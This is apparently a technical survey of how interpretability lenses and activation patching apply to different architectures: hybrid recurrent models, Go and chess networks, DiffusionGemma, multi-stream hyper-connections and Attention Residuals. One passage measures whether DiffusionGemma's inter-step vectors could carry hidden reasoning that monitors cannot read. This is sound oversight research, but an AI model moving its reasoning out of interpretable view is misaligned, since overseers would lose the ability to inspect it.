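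Accuracy at identifying the correct value among the eight candidates stayed at chance until layer 19, an attention layer, where it jumped two-thirds of the way to the full model's accuracy. On six general-knowledge benchmarks, accuracy instead rose gradually with depth.

Layer type therefore visibly affects the curve for this task, but most attention layers have no visible effect. The four before layer 19 did not change the readings. An ordinary transformer might also show a jump at the layer where an attention head finds the answer, so testing one as a control would help show how much of the pattern comes from mixing two types of layer.

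Some layers in the flat part of the curve do essential work. At the last token, Zeng and colleagues replaced the output of the three recurrent layers just before layer 19 with the output from a prompt that asked about a different word. The model then gave the other word's value in 99% of cases. Replacing the output of any other group of recurrent layers had no effect. The recurrent layers evidently work out which entry to look for, and the attention layer then looks it up, which is the only step the lens detects.

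In the 9-billion-parameter model, removing those three recurrent layers' contributions left accuracy at 100% because later attention layers compensated. The same removal in smaller models reduced accuracy to 13% or less. Removal alone would therefore not have revealed the layers' role in the larger model.

*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) found that early attention layers spread their attention almost evenly over the text, even inside a hybrid, while Mamba layers concentrate on nearby tokens. This difference in how the layers gather information does not show whether their updates refine a prediction.

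### A Go network without stage changes

A typical convolutional ResNet fails the second condition, because its state changes dimensions between stages. In the 110-layer CIFAR-10 network, the state shrinks from 16,384 numbers to 8,192 and then 4,096. The final classifier therefore fits only the last stage, where Jastrzębski and colleagues applied it.

Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, avoids the problem because all 40 blocks of its ResNet keep 256 channels for each of the 19 × 19 points on the board. The network's policy head turns the final state into a probability for each move. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) applied this head to the state after every block.

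The network applies a ReLU after the addition, so the result is not always the exact sum. If a channel has a value of 2 and the block adds −3, the result is 0 instead of −1, so the effective update is −2. Du rewrote each block as its input plus this effective update. Any network can be rewritten this way, but doing so is informative here because a ReLU leaves positive values unchanged.

On two example boards, the best moves began to stand out by about layer 10, but the readings were noisy and did not closely match the final output until after layer 30. Individual channels also kept their meanings across layers. Channel 166, for example, already resembled the final move preferences at the first layer. Du attributes this shared format to the residual connections. The ReLU probably also contributes, because it acts on each channel separately, which makes it harder for the network to rotate its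 coordinates.

Du then examined ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board. The chase succeeds unless one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, lies in its path. Across 50 pairs of positions, the typical probability of continuing the ladder was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

Copying a single channel's activations in the first five layers from the board with a breaker to the board without one produced 79.9% of this difference, measured in log probability. Information can travel only two points per block in any direction, and in one example information about the breaker needed at least four layers to reach the relevant move, so the network computes whether the ladder works almost as early as it can. Yet layers before the tenth had essentially no direct effect on the output. The early layers seem to compute the answer and later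 layers use it, which looks more like a circuit than gradual refinement.

### Post-norm models

Post-norm models normalise the stream after every addition, so a later layer changes the state even if it adds nothing. This makes it unclear what leaving out the later updates should mean. Paulo and colleagues doubted whether such models fit the iterative view at all.

For example, suppose a state is (1, −1, 1, −1), which already has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a normalisation multiplies the first two numbers by 2, the state becomes (2, −2, 1, −1). Applying the same normalisation again gives about (2.53, −2.53, 0.63, −0.63). The first number starts equal to the third, then becomes twice as large, then four times as large, although no block added anything.

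*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) therefore adapts the logit lens. The adapted lens sets all updates after the layer being read to zero but keeps the later normalisations, without their learned shifts. The paper applies it to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network is a 15-layer post-norm transformer. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token and scores a move from the final states of its starting and target squares (Jenner et al., 2024, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*).

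To check that the readings made sense, Sandmann and colleagues had the layers play chess against each other. The layers' Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from 351 at the input to 993 after the sixth layer. It reached only 1,117 after the twelfth, then climbed to 2,268 over the last three. So a lens can give meaningful results in a post-norm model, though this is only one architecture, and its readout is unusually direct.

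### Chess moves that the network finds and then drops

A layer's ranking of the possible moves barely correlated with the final ranking until the last few layers. The readings also stayed about equally spread out, so the network was reordering the moves instead of sharpening an early choice. In one puzzle, the top-ranked move changed from a capture to a check, then to a quiet rook move, and only at the end to the winning knight sacrifice.

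In other puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer and then dropped from first place. Some of these cases could be luck, since a weak player with many attempts will sometimes find the right move. But in 63.4% of 8,648 such puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention sublayer, and only the final feed-forward sublayer displaced it.

Jenner and colleagues showed that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose its next one. Sandmann and colleagues found the same mechanism in puzzles the network got wrong. In 61.6% of these puzzles, cutting the attention link that carries information to the first move's target square from that of the third move had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 links in that attention head.

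They suspected that a preference for safe play was overriding the solution, because the network often replaced sacrifices and checks with quiet moves. They tested this by steering the state after layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved without steering.

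This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors. But with the same steering, the model also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than restore lost solutions. Chess puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves, and a general push towards aggression would help with both kinds of puzzle.

The training objective does not explain the reversals. Leela's network learns to match the moves that a search program prefers, and in these puzzles the search would have put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The late layers move the policy toward that target in most positions but away from it in these. Late layers can also override correct answers in language models when the prompt contains false examples, a finding from *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2024) that Sandmann and colleagues note.

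### Diffusion adds a third axis

A text diffusion model writes many tokens at once and revises them in repeated denoising steps. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, for example, starts from a canvas of random tokens and runs a complete transformer on it at every step. Each state therefore has a position, a layer and a denoising step. Each token can attend to tokens before and after it in the canvas.

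Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that the model's residual stream does not continue from one step to the next. After the last layer, the model computes token probabilities for every position. It samples new tokens from these, keeps the high-confidence ones and replaces the uncertain ones with random tokens. At each position, it also averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If "cat" has the embedding (1,0) and a probability of 0.7, and "dog" has (0,1) and 0.3, the average is (0.7, 0.3). The next step passes this vector through a small network and adds the result to the embedding of the current token.

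These vectors could carry hidden reasoning across many steps. Engels and colleagues measured the longest chain of computation that never passes through an interpretable state. When the model ran 48 steps, this chain was 28.6 times as long as in the corresponding Gemma 4 model, or 1.1 times as long if the vectors between steps count as interpretable. But the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps.

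Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors are interpretable by using the logit lens to reduce each one to a few likely tokens. Keeping only the top eight tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%, preserved performance on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks. Most of the tokens above that threshold matched or resembled the final text at the same position or within ten positions on either side, though common words would often match by chance in a window that wide.

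*Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning?*, a follow-up post, found that even the single most likely token was mostly enough with more steps and gentler sampling. It also describes cases where the model uses the rest of the vector. When asked for a palindrome made of words, DiffusionGemma first wrote a sentence about falling leaves, then switched to "All for one and one for all." The second answer had become more likely over several steps before it appeared, and removing its tokens from the vectors could prevent the switch. The answer can therefore reverse across denoising steps as well as across layers.

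Progress from step to step also means something different here, because training directly rewards the model for removing noise, whereas ordinary training does not reward a middle layer for being close to the answer. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* also cautions that one can understand the variables passed between steps without understanding the algorithm that produces the answer.

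The follow-up post found that probes, steering vectors and Jacobian lenses fitted to Gemma largely worked on DiffusionGemma within each step, although the two models' states grew less similar with depth. Google DeepMind adapted DiffusionGemma from Gemma, so this result may not apply to diffusion models trained from scratch. A Jacobian lens fitted to DiffusionGemma itself has to average effects on earlier positions as well as later ones, because the model attends in both directions.

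### What has to be refitted

| Architecture | State | Axis of the path | Readout | What must change | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba and RWKV | residual stream | layers | unembedding | a tuned lens for each layer | predictions improve with depth |
| Mamba | recurrent state | tokens | Jacobian lens, then unembedding | a matrix for each layer's recurrent state | reveals concepts that the stream's lens misses |
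| Attention–recurrent hybrids | residual stream | layers | unembedding | nothing for the logit lens | retrieval appears suddenly at one attention layer |
| ResNets with stages | grid of channels | blocks within a stage | classifier | a new readout for each earlier stage | accuracy rises over the last stage |
| Leela Zero | 256 channels per board point | blocks | policy head | nothing, though the ReLU makes the additions inexact | good moves stand out early, ladder judgements form in the first five layers |
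| Leela Chess Zero | one vector per square | layers | policy head | the lens must keep later normalisations | strength rises with depth, but correct moves can disappear |
| DiffusionGemma | residual stream, plus tokens and vectors between steps | layers and denoising steps | unembedding | the Jacobian lens must cover positions in both directions | a few likely tokens preserve performance |

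## What happens when a model has several streams or learned connections between layers?

The models covered so far pass one residual stream from layer to layer. Some newer language models carry several streams, and others learn which earlier outputs to feed into each layer. In both cases, the vector a layer receives no longer holds everything that later layers can use.

### Hyper-connections

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced the single stream with n streams, usually four, which all start as copies of the token's embedding. Each attention or feed-forward sublayer reads a weighted mixture of the streams and computes one update from it. A matrix M mixes the streams, and the sublayer then adds its update to each of them with a separate weight. For stream i:

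xᵢ becomes Mᵢ₁x₁ + … + Mᵢₙxₙ + wᵢ·F(r₁x₁ + … + rₙxₙ)

The r's are the reading weights and the w's are the writing weights. The model learns all these numbers, and in the dynamic version they also vary with the token. With one stream and every weight equal to 1, the formula becomes h + F(h). After the last layer, the model adds the streams, normalises the sum and unembeds it. Extra streams add little computation because F still runs only once per sublayer, on a vector of the usual size.

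In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, four streams lowered perplexity from 18.0 to 17.5. Learned weights on a single stream raised it to 18.1, so the benefit depends on having several streams.

Zhu and colleagues also calculated how much each earlier layer contributes to the input of each later one. In a pre-norm transformer, all these contributions have a weight of 1. In the trained four-stream model, layers relied mostly on the few layers just before them and on some of the first layers. Layer 12 used so little of layer 11's output that the two could run in parallel. The embedding contributed to the input of most layers but not to the final output. The four-stream model can remove the embedding through its mixing weights, while an ordinary model has to add the embedding's negative.

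### What mixing preserves

Mixing can also destabilise a model, because the matrices of successive layers multiply together. If each one amplified a signal by 10%, the signal would be 3,000 times as large after 84 sublayers. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured amplification that peaked at about that level in a 27-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections, along with a sudden rise in its training loss.

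Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires M to be doubly stochastic, which means that it has no negative entries and that every row and every column sums to 1. The columns determine what happens to the sum of the streams. Mixing sends a share Mᵢⱼ of stream j to each stream i, and these shares add up to column j's total. If every column sums to 1, the sum of the streams, S, is the same before and after mixing. Only the update changes it:

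S becomes S + (w₁ + … + wₙ)·F(r₁x₁ + … + rₙxₙ)

The sum S therefore still changes by additive updates, like an ordinary residual stream. But the sublayer computes its update from its own mixture of the streams rather than from S.

For example, suppose the streams are (1,0) and (0,1), and M is [[0.9, 0.1], [0.1, 0.9]]. After mixing, the streams are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their sum is still (1,1), but a sublayer that reads only the first stream now receives (0.9, 0.1) instead of (1,0).

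If two streams start as (1, 0) and (0, 1), mixing them with the matrix [[0.9, 0.1], [0.5, 0.5]] turns them into (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). The matrix's rows sum to 1, but its columns sum to 1.4 and 0.6, so the sum of the streams changes from (1, 1) to (1.4, 0.6) even though no layer has added anything.

Real mHC models satisfy the column condition only approximately. They compute M by rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. Li, Sha and Yang (2026), in *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, point out that this procedure ends with the rows, which leaves a small error in the columns. These errors accumulate over many layers. In Xie and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model, the largest column total of the multiplied matrices was about 1.6, so the contents of one stream could count up to about 1.6 times in the final sum.

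Mixing also shrinks the differences between streams. In the first example, the difference falls from (1,−1) to (0.8,−0.8), and after ten mixings only 11% of it remains. Li and colleagues prove that differences shrink with any doubly stochastic matrix whose entries are all positive. They describe the extra streams as a fading memory of recent updates, on top of an average that behaves like a residual network. The differences last longer if M is close to the identity matrix. With 0.99 on the diagonal instead of 0.9, 82% of the difference would remain after ten mixings.

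### Reading several streams with one lens

With several streams, the logit lens can leave out the later layers' updates, but those layers would still mix the streams. If each column of the mixing matrices sums to 1 and the model adds up its streams at the end, this mixing does not affect the output, so one can apply the final normalisation and unembedding to the sum of the streams, S, at any layer.

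Some models combine their streams differently. *mHC-SSM* (2026) describes a model that takes a weighted average with learned weights. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the streams (1,0) and (0,1) combine to give (0.7, 0.3) before mixing, but (0.66, 0.34) after the mixing in the first example. A lens for such a model therefore has to apply all the remaining mixing matrices. If those matrices depend on the state, removing the later updates would change them too, so using the lens also requires an assumption about which matrices to apply.

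Even where the sum of the streams is the right thing to decode, it can miss information that the model uses. For example, the streams (1, 0) and (−1, 0) sum to zero, but a sublayer that reads them with weights 0.9 and 0.1 receives (0.8, 0). A probe trained on the concatenated streams could find such information.

### Removing streams and putting them back

In *Ablate and Rescue*, published in March 2026, Peng, Rai and colleagues tested what individual streams contribute. They trained and released a 781-million-parameter mHC model based on GPT-2, with 36 layers and four streams. They trained it on only about 3.2 billion tokens, and it passed a factual knowledge check on just 65 of 21,919 prompts. They therefore used KL divergence to measure how much each intervention changed the whole output distribution, instead of counting correct answers.

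They first compared the streams with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of states arrange the same inputs. By layer 12, streams 0 and 2 had become similar, as had streams 1 and 3. This pairing faded towards the output as all four became more alike. CKA ignores rotations, so a high score does not show that two streams share a format. If one stream were always the other rotated by 90 degrees, the two would score 1, but a layer trained on one would process the other incorrectly.

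Next, they ran pairs of prompts that differed in one word and copied a single stream at a single layer from one run into the other. Copying stream 0 or 2 changed the output more than copying stream 1 or 3. Copying stream 2 still had a strong effect well into the middle layers.

In the main experiment, they set two streams to zero at one layer, then restored one of them from the original run. They kept the mixing matrices fixed at their original values throughout. The recovery score is:

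recovery = 1 − (divergence with one stream restored) / (divergence with both removed)

If removing both streams causes a divergence of 2 and restoring one reduces it to 0.5, the recovery is 75%. The averages over all layers were:

| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
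| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are largely redundant, because either can make up for much of the loss. Streams 1 and 3 also look similar by CKA, but restoring stream 3 recovers about 16 percentage points more than restoring stream 1, so similar streams are not necessarily interchangeable. They found no case where both streams were needed and neither was enough alone.

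The recovery percentages make the evidence for redundancy look stronger than it is, because KL divergence grows with roughly the square of a small disturbance. If two streams each supply half of the evidence for a word, and neither has a copy of the other's half, removing both disturbs the logits twice as much as removing one, so the divergence is about four times as large. Restoring either stream then recovers 75%, close to the results for streams 0 and 2. Zeroing half the streams is a large disturbance, so the square rule is only a rough guide here. Comparing the changes in the logits would be a better test. If the changes from removing each stream separately add up to the change from removing both, the streams make separate contributions. If removing both has a much larger effect than that, each stream was making up for the loss of the other when only one was removed.

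When a model has several streams, patching only one can be misleading. Suppose two streams both hold (1,0), and the next sublayer reads their average. Replacing one with (0,1) from a run on another prompt gives the sublayer (0.5, 0.5), a blend that neither run would produce. If the output barely changes, the model may still use the information that was replaced, because another stream may also hold it or the next layers may give the patched stream a low weight. Replacing the whole state requires copying all the streams. The experimenter also has to decide whether to hold the reading, writing and mixing weights fixed, because in a normal run they would respond to the patch.

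### Do trained models use all their streams?

Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that small four-stream models relied mostly on one stream. That stream supplied most of each layer's input and received most of each update, and its vectors grew much longer than those of the other streams. From layer 4 onwards, it also held most of the interpretable features extracted from the four streams. After the first layers, the matrices that mix the streams were close to the identity. Fixing five out of every six of these matrices to the identity during training slightly improved the medium-sized model's perplexity, from 26.22 to 25.93.

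They suspect that starting the streams as identical copies is part of the cause. A small early difference in length can then decide which stream dominates, because a longer stream contributes more to what the layers read, which increases the difference. Letting the model scale each copy slightly differently at the start made the streams more equal in length and lowered perplexity to 25.65.

In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger released model with 43 layers, 284 billion parameters and four streams. A typical sublayer effectively used about two streams, but which two changed with depth. Streams 0 and 1 were the main inputs at 32 of the 44 sublayers in the first half, and streams 2 and 3 were the main inputs at 36 of the 42 in the second. After the first layer, the average cosine similarity between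 streams was about 0.40. A layer trajectory that followed only stream 0 would therefore track a vector that most later sublayers hardly use.

Most of the mixing between streams happens in the early layers. The reported matrices imply that each stream received about 9% of its contents from the others at each sublayer in the first half of the network, and about 2% in the second. Replacing the first half's mixing matrices with the identity raised perplexity by 41%, while replacing the second half's raised it by only 1.9%. Fixing each early matrix to its average over many tokens raised perplexity by just 0.2%. This helps in building a lens, because the lens can use the same matrices for every token.

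Zhao and colleagues also removed the weakest connections between sublayers and streams. Keeping only the three largest reading or writing weights for each token had little effect. Keeping only the two largest writing weights reduced accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 96% to 58%, but barely changed most of the other benchmark scores.

Other developers have simplified the design. According to Zhao and colleagues, Tencent's Hy4-preview has four streams and fixes the mixing matrix to the identity, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses data-dependent gates across four branches. Identity mixing conserves the sum of the streams exactly.

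### Layers that choose among earlier outputs

Attention Residuals, which the Kimi team introduced in 2026, replace the running sum altogether. As *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains, the team wanted to prevent dilution, in which each layer's share of a pre-norm stream shrinks as the stream grows. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula for a sublayer's input:

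a = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ

Here v₀ is the token's embedding, and v₁ to vₖ are the outputs of all earlier sublayers. The sublayer scores each vector by taking the dot product of its normalised form with a learned query vector, then applies a softmax to the scores to get weights that are positive and sum to 1. If the embedding is (1, 0), the only earlier output is (0, 1), and their scores are 0 and 1.1, the weights are about 0.25 and 0.75, so the input is about (0.25, 0.75).

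In an ordinary language model, everything that later layers use from earlier computation at the same token passes through the residual stream. With Attention Residuals, one sublayer might give the embedding almost no weight, so that its input contains hardly a trace of it, while the next might receive the embedding almost unchanged. A probe that fails to find a word in one sublayer's input therefore does not show that the model has lost the word.

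Intervening on a sublayer's input changes that sublayer's output, but later sublayers can still read the original outputs of all the sublayers before it. Removing a piece of information from the rest of the computation therefore requires editing every stored vector that contains it, and after 40 sublayers there are 41 stored vectors.

A block version stores fewer vectors by adding the outputs within each group of sublayers and keeping only the sum. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model that uses groups of eight sublayers, or four transformer layers. After 40 sublayers, it stores only six vectors: the embedding and five group sums. Within a group, the outputs still add up as in a short residual stream, but each sublayer can also read the sums from earlier groups.

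A logit lens would need a new definition here because, if the final readout also uses softmax weights, leaving out the later outputs raises the weights of the earlier ones. With final weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, dropping the third output changes the first two weights to 0.4 and 0.6.

Some evidence suggests that trained models make limited use of this choice. Luo and Cai (2026) report in *Delta Attention Residuals* that the weights become nearly uniform in deeper layers, with a maximum of about 0.2. If the weights were exactly uniform, the layer would behave like one in a pre-norm transformer, because its input would be the ordinary residual sum divided by the number of outputs, and the normalisation at the start of the sublayer would remove the difference in scale. But a maximum of 0.2 means uniform weights only if there are five outputs, and with 50 outputs it is ten times the uniform weight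 of 0.02.

Luo and Cai also describe the standard method as choosing among accumulated states, whereas *Depth Memory* and *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) describe it as choosing among separate outputs. Accumulated states resemble each other much more, which alone would make the weights more uniform, so the finding may not apply to the version in the formula.

### Concatenation and long skip connections

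Older designs also give layers direct access to earlier outputs. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) contrasts Attention Residuals with DenseNet, an image classifier in which each layer receives all earlier outputs joined end to end. If the first layer's input has 64 channels and every layer produces 32, the fourth layer receives 64 + 3 × 32 = 160 channels. A layer could imitate a residual sum of equal-sized outputs by applying the same weights W to each, since Wa + Wb = W(a + b). It can also apply different weights to each output, so the outputs don't have to share a format.

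The joined vector holds everything that later layers can read, and the newest output is only part of it. Because the vector keeps growing, the logit lens fails here, as it does across the stages of a ResNet. DenseFormer, a transformer variant, avoids the growth by taking a learned weighted average of earlier outputs. MUDDFormer makes the connection weights depend on the input.

U-Net, an image network that many image generators have used, has a few long skip connections instead. Its first half reduces the image to a small grid of features, and its second half enlarges the grid. At each resolution, a skip connection carries features from the first half straight to the second, so the small grid in the middle doesn't need to store fine detail. If you replaced that grid with one from another image, the later layers would still receive the original image's edges and textures through the skip connections.
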